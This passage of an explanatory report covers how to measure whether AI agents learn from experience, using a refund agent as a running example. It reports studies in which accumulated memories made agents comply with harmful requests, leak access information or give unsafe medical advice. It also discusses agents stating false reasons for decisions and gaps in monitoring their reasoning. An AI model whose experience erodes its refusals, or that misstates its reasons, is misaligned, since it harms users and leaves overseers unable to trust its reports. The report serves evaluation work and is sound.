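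If memory raises accuracy by 8 percentage points, random assignment will give about 45 of the 560 customers in the reset arm a wrong decision that the agent would have got right with its memory. To reduce this harm, the shop can send only one customer in ten to the reset arm. That arm then needs about 324 cases and makes about 26 extra mistakes, but the whole test needs 3,240 scored cases instead of 1,120. Alternatively, staff can check the reset arm's decisions before customers see them, as long as the shop scores the agent's original decisions. The reset arm may also make better decisions than the arm with memory, since some memories were harmful in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

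The shop must also stop the reset arm from writing to the memory. Otherwise the agent with memory will learn from the reset agent's decisions, and the shop will no longer be testing the memory that the agent builds up in normal use. Even if nothing leaks, the agent with memory gathers experience more slowly in a long test with an equal split than in normal use, because it handles only half of the requests.

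Some agents find their old work even after a reset. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Apple for running long simulations of agents. The researchers switched off the memory of two agent programs, Claude Code and Hermes, but left a tool for searching transcripts of earlier sessions. Most models seldom used it, but Gemini 3.7 Flash used it for 7.6 per cent of its tool calls and recovered rules from earlier sessions. In Claude Code, Gemini scored 63.9 per cent without memory, while the nine other models scored between 40.2 and 52.0 per cent. Part of that lead probably comes from experience that the reset failed to remove. If so, the measured gain from experience is too small for Gemini.

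### Replaying cases in a sandbox

A shop that doesn't want to give real customers the weaker agent can replay recorded requests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems where a refund moves no money. This is also safer for any agent whose mistakes are hard to undo. The shop should replay the requests both with and without memory, because if it compared live decisions made with memory to sandbox decisions made without it, it would count differences between the sandbox and the real systems as gains from memory.

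The memory has to date from before the replayed cases. If the shop replays March's requests with June's memory, the agent may look up how each case ended. The reset run must not store anything either, since it could record the answer to a case that the agent with memory is about to decide. Replaying a March request in June may also lead the agent to conclude that the return period has expired. Jung and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent and its memory a simulated clock that skips idle time. Forty calendar days of simulated work took a median of 5.9 hours.

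A replay has no recorded answer when the reset agent asks the customer for something the original agent never requested, such as a photograph. The shop can use a language model to play the customer, but then the result depends on how well that model imitates real customers. The shop can also replay only the requests that the agent can decide from the first message and the order record, but then the result applies only to those requests.

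The shop also has to decide whether the memory may change during the test. Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) tested memory systems both ways in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, keeping the agent the same. They let the agent collect experience on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. With the memory frozen, the score shows how well the agent uses what it has already stored. If the memory keeps updating, the score also includes what the agent learns during the test. The researchers froze the memory while searching for better designs because this made the scores less variable. For the refund agent, a frozen copy is the better choice when the shop wants to know how much the memory helps on a particular day.

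### Repeating the test

An agent may stop learning and still show a positive gain. If it picked up its most useful lessons in the first six weeks, it could show a gain of 8 points every quarter from then on. To find out whether the gain is still growing, the shop has to repeat the test, but the difference between two gains is noisier than either gain alone. With 560 cases per arm, each gain has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5.6 points, and the change from one test to the next has a margin of about 7.9 points. An increase from 8 to 11 points could therefore be chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 8,000 cases per arm in each test.

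Saved copies of the memory make this test easier. In July, the shop can replay the same new requests with the memory saved at the end of March, the memory saved at the end of June, and no memory. If June's copy does no better than March's, the three months of experience between them added little. All three runs use July's model and requests, so a provider's update in May cannot distort the comparison.

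The design of an agent's memory may limit how long the gain from it keeps growing. Copilot deletes its notes after 28 days, but the agent can keep a useful one by checking it and storing it again (GitHub, 2026, *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*). Once old notes disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, the gain may level off, even though the agent still writes notes every day.

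### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, published in June 2026, applies the comparison with a reset run to six sequences of problems. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover while working through it.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
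| Software repair | 19 | Where two projects keep their main code and tests | Fixing a bug in few steps |
| Disease studies | 20 | How patient traits affect survival across five biased studies | Predicting survival in 36 groups |
| Database questions | 40 | What obscure table and column names mean | Answering correctly with few queries |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Winning chips |
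| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | Forecasting demand accurately |

Each task in the benchmark had to leave a new system plenty of room to improve, which ruled out anything a model could already know from its training. The problems within a task had to share a structure, and feedback from the early ones had to help with later ones. Two of the researchers checked each task against these criteria. Two or three specialists in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early steps carried over and whether an agent would measurably improve. The criteria also apply to the shop, where even a perfect memory will produce no gain if the disputes have nothing in common.

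Some tasks change partway through. After the twentieth database question, for example, the researchers altered tables and columns so that part of what the agent had learned became wrong.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and a memory method. The simplest method, full context, keeps the whole history in the text the model reads. With a notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, a similar program from OpenAI, each kept one continuous conversation and condensed it when it grew too long.

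| Memory | Model | Normalised gain, per cent | Cost of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
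| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to it. That fraction understates how well it did, because some of the maximum scores can't be reached. For example, a perfect score on the database task requires the agent to answer all 40 questions, including the first, without making any queries.

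Asawa and colleagues conclude that full context outperforms systems built to manage memory, but comparisons within a single model only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, full context clearly beat ACE and the notepad but tied with Mem0. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored slightly higher than full context, though the difference was within the margin of error. ACE was the most expensive system in the table and had one of the smallest gains, although it scored highest on software repair.

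The intervals are also narrower than they should be. The researchers ran each system with memory five times (Codex mostly once), shuffling the problems where the task allowed it, but ran the reset baseline only once. On each task, the error they report for the gain equals the error for the score with memory, so it leaves out any random variation in the baseline.

Memory lowered the score in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task, though often by less than the margin of error. The largest loss was in poker, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the unit of stake) over 120 hands when it had no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 with its notepad. On the disease studies, an operator who chose a system by gain alone would have picked the least accurate of the 12. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain but still the lowest score, since its score without notes was even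 lower.

One of the published traces shows how feedback can mislead an agent. In the sales task, an agent whose forecast had scored 0.945 decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York. It predicted flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years, and its overall score fell to 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated the same product and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year, from 321 to 580. Each time, it reacted to the latest result and ignored what it had seen of long-run demand.

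### Stability and plasticity

Asawa and colleagues also split the normalised gain into two parts that add up to the whole. They call each stretch of a task with the same conditions a variant, such as a run of hands against one type of poker opponent. Stability is the gain on the first problem of each variant, where the agent can rely only on what it learned before. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining problems, where the agent has already had some feedback on the new conditions. Each part is weighted by its share of the problems:

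stability = share of first problems × (mean score with memory − mean reset score, on first problems) / (maximum − mean reset score on all problems)

Plasticity uses the same formula, but with the remaining problems instead of the first ones. If the shop starts selling furniture, the gain on the first furniture dispute counts toward stability, and the gain on later ones counts toward plasticity.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable gain but adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no stability, which suggests that they improved within a variant but lost the benefit when conditions changed. This evidence is limited because few problems start a new variant, including only 5 of the 120 poker hands. A separate test for forgetting would score the agent on the earlier kind of work again.

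### Results from newer models

In July 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed 12 systems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full context ranked first. Results for later models come from other tests, which measure somewhat different things.

Jung and colleagues found that memory helped much more consistently than it had in Continual Learning Bench. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 346 rounds of office work over 30 simulated workdays. The version with memory beat the version without it in all 70 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, for example, scored 48.6 per cent without memory, 60.4 per cent with the program's built-in memory and 74.0 per cent with an added system called Hindsight. But added systems scored lower than the built-in memory alone in 11 of 50 cases.

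The two studies differ in what an agent can rely on without a memory system. Jung and colleagues' agents stopped and restarted between sessions, as most deployed agents do, so they could not keep the entire history in context. The work also depended on rules from earlier sessions that an agent without memory had little chance of guessing. Each percentage comes from a single run of 346 rounds, with a margin of error of around 5 points, so many of the smaller differences between memory systems may be due to chance.

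*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from their own fields, such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In the chip-design example, the agent compares two versions of a processor core, diagnoses a fault, adapts the fix to the older version, checks its security and then writes a notice for customers. Later levels draw on files and findings from earlier ones. The agents could carry notes and skills from task to task, but their weights stayed fixed.

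The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and agent software twice. In the first run, an agent had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could try once more. The median improvement was 5.3 points. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best in both runs, passing 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels in the first and 47.7 per cent in the second. It completed all five levels in only 28 of the 120 tasks.

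The 5.3 points don't measure how much the agent gained from experience, because even a person with no memory of earlier tasks would do better with a hint and another attempt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a separate comparison that resets the agent before each task and keeps everything else the same.

In the second run, the median agent also passed 55 per cent of the second levels it reached and 80 per cent of the fifth. This increase is not clear evidence of learning, because only agents that had passed four levels of a task reached the fifth, and they had mostly done so on tasks that suited them. Experience may have helped as well, but we cannot separate its effect from this selection using these figures. A shop would have the same problem if it stopped using the agent with customers it had failed and then measured its success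 with the rest.

Grading adds some uncertainty. An AI judge agreed with human graders on 96.9 per cent of individual criteria, but a level has about 27 criteria on average and an agent has to meet all of them. One wrong verdict can therefore make an agent fail a level it should have passed.

Newer models did not reliably do better. With the same agent software, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 21.0 per cent of levels in the first run, version 3.7 passed 25.3 per cent and version 3.8 passed 21.2 per cent. These total scores do not show whether the ability to learn changed. Epoch AI's experiments could address that question because they include ablated runs for comparison, in which the researchers remove part of the system. By September 2026, however, it had stopped publishing charts of those results and analysed them only internally.

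### Whether short tests understate learning

A defender of learning agents can reply that these benchmarks are too short. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench contain between 12 and 120 problems, and Asawa and colleagues concede that real deployments last longer. The refund agent might need months to see enough cases of a rare type of fraud to recognise it. Also, none of the 12 systems changed its weights, so the results don't cover agents that learn through further training.

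Length also affects which kind of memory looks best. Full context works well while the whole history fits into what the model can read. After ten thousand refunds it won't fit, and the agent will have to select or condense its experience. The success of full context on a run of 40 database questions is therefore weak evidence against memory systems for an agent that runs for a year.

But a longer period doesn't necessarily favour the agent. In the sales task, the best system's score had risen by the third forecast and then stayed about the same. Harmful lessons also take time to appear. The agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation behaved safely until round 60, and four of the six sequences in Continual Learning Bench end before that point. GitHub's test used live work, but the published figures give only one overall difference and don't show whether it grew or shrank as the notes accumulated.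 The shop would have to repeat the comparison with its own requests to find out how the effect of experience on its refund agent changes over time.

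## Forgetting, outdated memories and lessons that do not transfer

An agent's memory can raise its average score on disputed refunds by 8 points while lowering its score on some of them. Suppose half of the disputes concern broken goods, 30 per cent missing parcels and 20 per cent late returns. If the agent scores 20 points higher with memory than without it on broken goods and 2 points higher on missing parcels, but 13 points lower on late returns, the average gain is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 13 = 8 points.

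*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that raised the average score of an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 41.1 to 48.0 per cent over nine sets of test tasks. On web browsing, however, the agent's score fell from 48.1 to 34.1 per cent, and it did about as badly with the three other memory systems tested.

The shop therefore has to measure the gain for each kind of request, and more than once. Retention is how much of an earlier gain remains after time has passed and the agent has stored other things. Adaptation is how quickly the agent adjusts to a change in the rules or facts, and how much this disrupts its other behaviour. Transfer is how much experience with one kind of task helps with another. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at the rest. For example, an agent whose memory never changes forgets nothing but keeps applying rules that the shop has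 dropped.

### Testing retention, adaptation and transfer

To test retention, the shop re-runs an old kind of task. Suppose that in March the memory raises the agent's score on broken lamps from 60 to 72 per cent, a gain of 12 points. From April the agent handles mostly furniture. In September the shop replays lamp cases that never entered the memory, and the agent scores 66 per cent with its September memory and 60 without it. The gain has fallen to 6 points, so the agent has retained half of it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a paper that proposes a framework for studying agent memory, defines this ratio as

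retained gain = Δ(d, m) / Δ₀

Here Δ₀ is the gain right after learning, and Δ(d, m) is the gain after a delay d and m further updates to the memory. The ratio is meaningful only if Δ₀ is positive, because otherwise there is no gain to lose. Delay and updates need separate records because either can cause forgetting. A store that deletes notes after 28 days can lose the lamp lessons even in a month with few new cases, while a busy week of furniture cases can bury them under newer notes. The ratio is also noisy. Even with 560 cases per arm, the fall from 12 to 6 could be due to chance.

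To test adaptation, the shop changes a rule and counts the tasks until the agent follows it. For example, it extends its return period from 30 to 60 days on 1 June. It counts only returns made between day 31 and day 60, because only those show which rule the agent is using. The agent refuses the first six, accepts the seventh, refuses two more and accepts every one from the tenth onwards. It therefore takes seven cases to first apply the new rule and ten to recover, and it wrongly refuses eight customers. The shop needs to decide beforehand what counts as recovery, such as ten correct decisions in a row.

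The test also has to replay cases under rules that stayed the same, such as a 14-day limit on returning opened software. An agent that responded to the change by accepting every late return would seem to adapt at once, and only the software cases would expose the mistake. If the agent is slow to adapt, running it again with its memory reset helps locate the cause. If it reads the new policy manual and decides the first case correctly only without its memory, it has been following old lessons over the manual.

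The shop can test transfer by giving the agent a kind of task it has never seen. If it starts selling concert tickets, it can run the first ticket disputes twice, once with the existing memory and once with none, before the agent stores any lessons about tickets. The framework paper separates three degrees of difficulty: a near-copy of an earlier case, a new variant of a familiar task, and a different task with the same underlying structure. If the agent has already handled a broken lamp, a broken mirror is a new variant, while a cancelled concert is a different task that still requires comparing a customer's claim with a supplier's record. Success on near-copies may only mean that the agent found the old answer. The shop should also count how often the memory turned a right decision into a wrong one, because memory can improve decisions on average and still make them worse for some customers.

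### Backward and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave formulas for forgetting and transfer. They trained image classifiers on a series of T tasks and, after each one, tested the classifier on all of them. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after learning task i, and b(j) the accuracy on task j before any learning. Backward transfer is the average change on earlier tasks by the end of the series:

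backward transfer = sum of [R(T, i) − R(i, i)] for i = 1 to T − 1, divided by T − 1

Forward transfer is the average head start on a task that the system has not yet learned:

forward transfer = sum of [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)] for i = 2 to T, divided by T − 1

The last task has no backward transfer and the first has no forward transfer. For the shop, A could be broken goods, B missing parcels and C late returns. The formulas don't use the cells with a dash.

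| Time of test | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | – | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After learning A | 0.80 | 0.55 | – |
| After learning B | – | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| After learning C | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Between learning A and the end, the agent's score on A fell by 0.15. Its score on B rose by 0.02, so backward transfer is (−0.15 + 0.02) / 2 = −0.065. Experience with A had raised its score on B by 0.05 before it learned B, and experience with A and B raised its score on C by 0.02, so forward transfer is (0.05 + 0.02) / 2 = +0.035. The final average is 0.72, which on its own does not show that the agent used to be much better at A. Backward transfer also understates the drop on A because it includes the small improvement on B.

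Negative backward transfer can be severe when learning changes a system's weights. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The network reached an accuracy of 0.89 after five passes over a mix of examples from all the tasks. When it learned the tasks in sequence, with five passes over each, its final accuracy was 0.43 and backward transfer was −0.40. With one pass over each, accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. The network evidently had the capacity to learn all 20 tasks, but more practice on each new task made it forget more of the earlier ones.

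The shop can fill the first row of the table using a reset run and the other rows using saved copies of the memory, with the same model throughout. A full table for ten kinds of request has 100 cells below the first row, so at 200 cases per cell the shop would need to score 20,000 decisions. Most operators will have to limit the table to a few important kinds of request.

### Four gates between a lesson and a better decision

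An agent that stores its lessons as text can keep a lesson word for word and still lose the benefit of it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists four gates that a lesson must pass: preservation, access, utilisation and effect. Suppose the return period changes, staff reverse a refusal, and the agent writes the lesson "accept returns up to 60 days". That lesson can fail at any of the four gates.

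| Gate | How the new lesson can fail | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation: is it still stored? | The software merges it with older lessons on late returns and keeps the 30-day limit | Search the memory store |
| Access: does the agent find it? | The agent reads the three lessons most similar to the request, and all three are old ones | Look up in the trace which lessons it retrieved |
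| Utilisation: does it affect the decision? | The agent has both the old and the new lesson in its context and follows the old one | Replay the case without the new lesson and see whether the decision changes |
| Effect: does the decision improve? | The agent also applies 60 days to opened software, where the limit is still 14 | Score the decisions against those of a reset run |

Suppose 100 returns depend on the new rule. The lesson is in the store for 95 of them, the agent retrieves it for 60, follows it in 54 and reaches the right decision in 50. Access is the weakest gate, since the agent finds the lesson in only 63 per cent of the cases where it is stored. Perfect storage would raise the number of right decisions from 50 to about 53. Raising access to 95 per cent would raise it to about 75, provided the later gates worked as well as before. The paper hypothesises that the least reliable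 gate limits the result, but does not test this. The gates can also affect each other. A larger store preserves more lessons, but the agent then has to find the new one among more of them.

Deleting the old 30-day lesson may not remove its influence. The agent may have used it to write a broader lesson, such as "be firm about late returns", which stays in memory. Deletion can also remove a rule the agent still needs. If orders placed before 1 June still fall under the old limit, the agent needs the 30-day rule for several more weeks, and the shop should attach dates to both lessons instead of deleting one.

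### How much agents forget in experiments

Qiu and colleagues compared four ways of storing experience. Synapse retrieves similar traces, ExpeL records general insights, and AutoSkill extracts reusable skills from successful runs. LifeMem, their own system, groups traces that follow similar steps, even if they come from different settings, and then writes a skill for each group. The researchers gave the agents 12,489 training examples from ten environments, one kind of work at a time, and tested them on 1,230 tasks.

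The first kind of work was embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated house or science laboratory. Because these tasks came first, what the agent learned from them had to last through the most later experience. The table shows backward transfer on these tasks.

| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | −3.85 | −3.17 | +1.65 |
| ExpeL | +8.81 | +3.29 | +3.52 |
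| AutoSkill | −28.97 | −17.03 | +7.11 |
| LifeMem | +14.84 | −1.82 | +9.27 |

The figures are percentage changes relative to the earlier score, not differences in points, so task A in the worked example lost 0.15 / 0.80, or about 19 per cent. The design of a memory can matter a great deal: with GPT-4o-mini, the figures range from −28.97 to +14.84. AutoSkill's agent ended at 12.4 per cent on the embodied tasks, barely above the 10.6 per cent of an agent without memory, while LifeMem's reached 45.7 per cent. But AutoSkill had positive backward transfer with Qwen3-32B, and LifeMem's was slightly negative with DeepSeek-V3.2, so an operator can't assume that a memory system which resists forgetting with one model will still do so after a model upgrade.

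The main experiment also favoured the agents by grouping similar tasks together, whereas a shop's requests arrive mixed. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, LifeMem's average score fell from 44.1 to 39.6 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 48.0 to 44.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Waiting until five new cases of the same kind had accumulated before storing them together recovered part of the loss.

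Qiu and colleagues tested transfer by moving agents from retail to airline customer service. LifeMem raised the success rate from 0.32 to 0.38 with GPT-4o-mini and from 0.38 to 0.44 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Synapse and ExpeL both lowered it to 0.26 with GPT-4o-mini but raised it slightly with DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper lists airline tasks instead of retail ones as training data. This may be a labelling error, but it leaves some doubt about whether the test tasks were new to the agents.

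The order of tasks can change which agent scores best. In a preliminary experiment in *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. Clin, an agent that stores rules about cause and effect, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other. Four agents and two orders are too few to show how often rankings change, but a shop that compares memory systems on replayed cases should try several orders.

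For their main study, the researchers controlled what each agent experienced before a test. They chose 120 programming tasks and 120 tasks that require tools, then estimated which tasks help or harm which others by showing three language models one task as a worked example and recording whether their scores on another task rose or fell. They built each sequence around a probe, a task that the agent attempts without storing anything from it. The agent attempted the probe at the start, again after five helpful tasks, and then after every 6 to 12 of another 100 tasks. In some sequences 70 per cent of those 100 tasks were helpful, and in others 70 per cent were harmful. Eight agents, all built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, went through 50 sequences of each type, repeating each sequence five times.

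On the programming tasks, all eight agents ended the mostly harmful sequences below the level they had reached after the five helpful tasks. Five of them did so even when most of the later tasks were helpful. HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves records of earlier tasks, gained from experience but then forgot much of what it had gained. Yang and colleagues define forward transfer as the average improvement of the later probes over the first one. They count later falls from the score after the five helpful tasks as forgetting, and later rises above it as backward transfer. In the mostly harmful programming sequences, HippoRAG-v2 had the highest forward transfer of the eight, at 7.0 points. Its forgetting was 16.2 points and its backward transfer 6.0, a net loss of about 10.2 points. The five helpful tasks must therefore have raised its score by about 17.2 points, of which it kept 7.0, or roughly 41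 per cent.

The same arithmetic makes it harder to compare forgetting between the two types of sequence. BGE-M3 RAG, a simpler retrieval agent, forgot 18.1 points in the mostly harmful programming sequences and 11.5 in the mostly helpful ones. But it had more to lose in the mostly harmful sequences, where it had gained about 20 points from the five helpful tasks, compared with only 6 in the mostly helpful ones.

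A smaller experiment avoids this problem by using the same probe with different histories. The agents attempted a programming probe three times, with five other tasks between each attempt. When the first five tasks were helpful, all eight agents improved, but five lost part of the improvement after the harmful tasks that followed. When the harmful tasks came first, seven of the eight recovered after the helpful ones. Recent experience mattered most, which suggests that the shop could get a poor result on lamps only because it ran the test after a week of furniture.

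Yang and colleagues also tried a filter that checks each retrieved item against the current task, then keeps it, shortens it to a general hint or drops it. The filter reduced forgetting in every condition for the three agents they tested, by as much as 16.8 points for HippoRAG-v2. But it also lowered AutoSkill's average programming score by 2 to 3 points, so reducing forgetting did not always improve performance.

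### Harmful lessons

An agent may do harm by following a remembered lesson in a situation where it does not apply. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, a medical agent's memory held past cases in which reassuring the patient had worked well. When a user reported having been shot, the agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing. Another agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, based on a fixed list of fields such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool had suited its original task, and nobody had attacked or misled the agent.

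Experience can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same team let a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies over three rounds of software repairs. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful programming requests. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

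Some of this decline might have come from the longer context rather than from what the memories contained. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful instructions. All seven models carried out more of these instructions with the memories than without them. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent without memories and 51 per cent when it learned during use. When equally long additions to the instructions replaced the memories, it carried out 38 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 22 per cent with the memories and stayed at 17 with the longer instructions. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase.

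The researchers then read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory described how to carry out a task but not when to stop. In 39 per cent of the household cases with Claude, however, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent completed a harmful task that it would previously have failed. That part of the increase in unsafe responses is evidence of greater competence rather than less caution.

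No model returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience, and safety declined further in tests beyond 800 steps. Storing examples of refusals limited the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A refund agent with many stored refusals could likewise start refusing honest customers.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The agents could revise their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary requests. The researchers then switched off learning and gave the same new tasks to each agent and to a copy that had never learned. In one example, feedback led an agent to adopt a new general instruction, and it later disclosed access information that the recipient did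 not need, while the copy did not disclose it. The agents that had learned completed more tasks than their copies in all but one comparison, but every combination of model and update type also produced safety failures.

The researchers revised tasks until the learning agent failed and its copy remained safe, so the copies' good record comes partly from the selection. For the same reason, the results can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Kimi K2.5, one of the three language models under test, also judged whether a learned update had caused each failure. The pairs do show that harmful lessons can arise from ordinary requests.

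The shop can run the same kind of paired test on claims where caution is the right response. Suppose it replays 200 suspicious claims, and the agent passes 180 to staff without its memory but only 150 with it. The average gain may not reveal this 15-point loss, which lowers the average by only 0.75 points if suspicious claims make up 5 per cent of disputes. The shop should also replay 200 honest claims, because an agent that passed everything to staff would do perfectly on the suspicious ones.

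## Testing whether an agent's stated reasons are readable and true

The refund agent may cite "30-day limit exceeded" for refusing a return when the real reason was the customer's five earlier refunds. To detect this, the shop has to separate the agent's decision from its stated reason, then check that reason against cases in which one fact is different.

### Actions, reasoning and explanations

A trace can hold three records of the same decision. The action log lists what the agent did, such as opening the order, retrieving the policy paragraph on late returns and sending a refusal. The software around the model writes this log, so it does not depend on what the model claims. The written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, is the text the model produces before or while it decides. An explanation is what the agent writes afterwards, for the customer or for a staff member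 who asks why.

Explanations are the least closely connected to the decision. If someone asks on Friday why the agent refused a return on Tuesday, the model reads what is left of the trace and writes a plausible answer, which a different model could do just as well.

The shop can check some claims against the action log with almost no effort. If the explanation mentions the courier's photograph and the agent never opened it, the claim is false. But the log can't show which record the agent relied on if it opened both the delivery record and the customer's refund history.

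Operators of the main commercial models can't read the models' raw reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's API never returns a Claude model's raw reasoning, but it can return a summary that a different model writes. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, operators get the summary only if they request it. OpenAI's API doesn't return raw reasoning either, though operators can request summaries.

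| Record | What produces it | Can the operator see it with these hosted models? |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software around the model | Yes, if the operator stores it |
| Written reasoning | The model, before or during the decision | No |
| Summary of the reasoning | At Anthropic, a second model | On request, but not always |
| Explanation | The model, after the decision | Yes |

An operator that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has more of the model's reasoning to examine. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks firms that host the company's open-weight model to return the raw reasoning by default.

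Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an operator has no original to compare them with. If a summary leaves out the customer's earlier refunds, the operator can't tell whether they were missing from the original reasoning or the summariser dropped them. Summaries can also be missing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found up to 80 per cent of them absent on long simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, developers discussed one setting that had started returning empty summaries while the others still worked.

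The shop should therefore count the traces that contain no reasoning text and record why the text is missing. With Claude models, an empty reasoning block means the model reasoned but the API withheld the text. If there is no block, the model may have skipped reasoning because the request was simple.

Asking the agent to copy its reasoning into its reply does not reliably solve this problem. Anthropic warns that several of its models might refuse. The shop can still require the agent to briefly state the rule and the facts behind each decision, but someone has to test whether that explanation is true.

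### Legibility and coverage

Legibility is how easily a person can follow the written reasoning. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the decision is written down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses an AI judge to score each from 0 to 4. The judge's instructions include several answers to an easy question in English: how long is the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4?

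| Written reasoning (the final answer is 5 each time) | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and works through each step | 4 | 4 |
| The same argument, but in German | 0 | 4 |
| States only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Random characters | 0 | 0 |
| Works through each step, then rejects the result and settles on 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last row gets full marks even though the reasoning contradicts the answer, because a reader can still find every step that leads to 5. The researchers wanted to measure only whether the necessary reasoning is present and readable, and left contradictions to a separate test.

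For the refund agent, "bought on 3 May, returned on 20 June, which is 48 days, and the limit is 30" would score 4 on both scales. "Outside the policy" is just as legible but has poor coverage. If the agent actually refused because of the earlier refunds, the sentence about the dates would still score 4 on both, so high scores mean that staff have something to check but don't show that it was the agent's actual reason.

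Emmons and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by deliberately damaging reasoning. They took a good solution to a chemistry problem, made one set of copies increasingly flowery or nonsensical, and removed more and more steps from another. They adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched those they had assigned to the copies. On a larger set of examples, they encoded the text, rewrote it in an invented language or deleted paragraphs. Undamaged reasoning scored close to the maximum. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50 per cent of the maximum when they made the text harder to read, and coverage scores fell clearly when they removed steps.

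They then scored five models from 2025 on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. All five scored above 97 per cent for legibility and above 95 per cent for coverage. Where coverage lapsed, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations, and Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess. Because the scores are so close to the maximum, the measure hardly distinguishes the models and is mainly useful for detecting a later fall.

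A change of judge can be mistaken for a fall in legibility. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Qwen3's legibility score dropped from 97.3 to 93.6 per cent, although its reasoning was the same. A more capable judge may also fill in a missing step without noticing the gap. The shop should therefore keep the same judge throughout.

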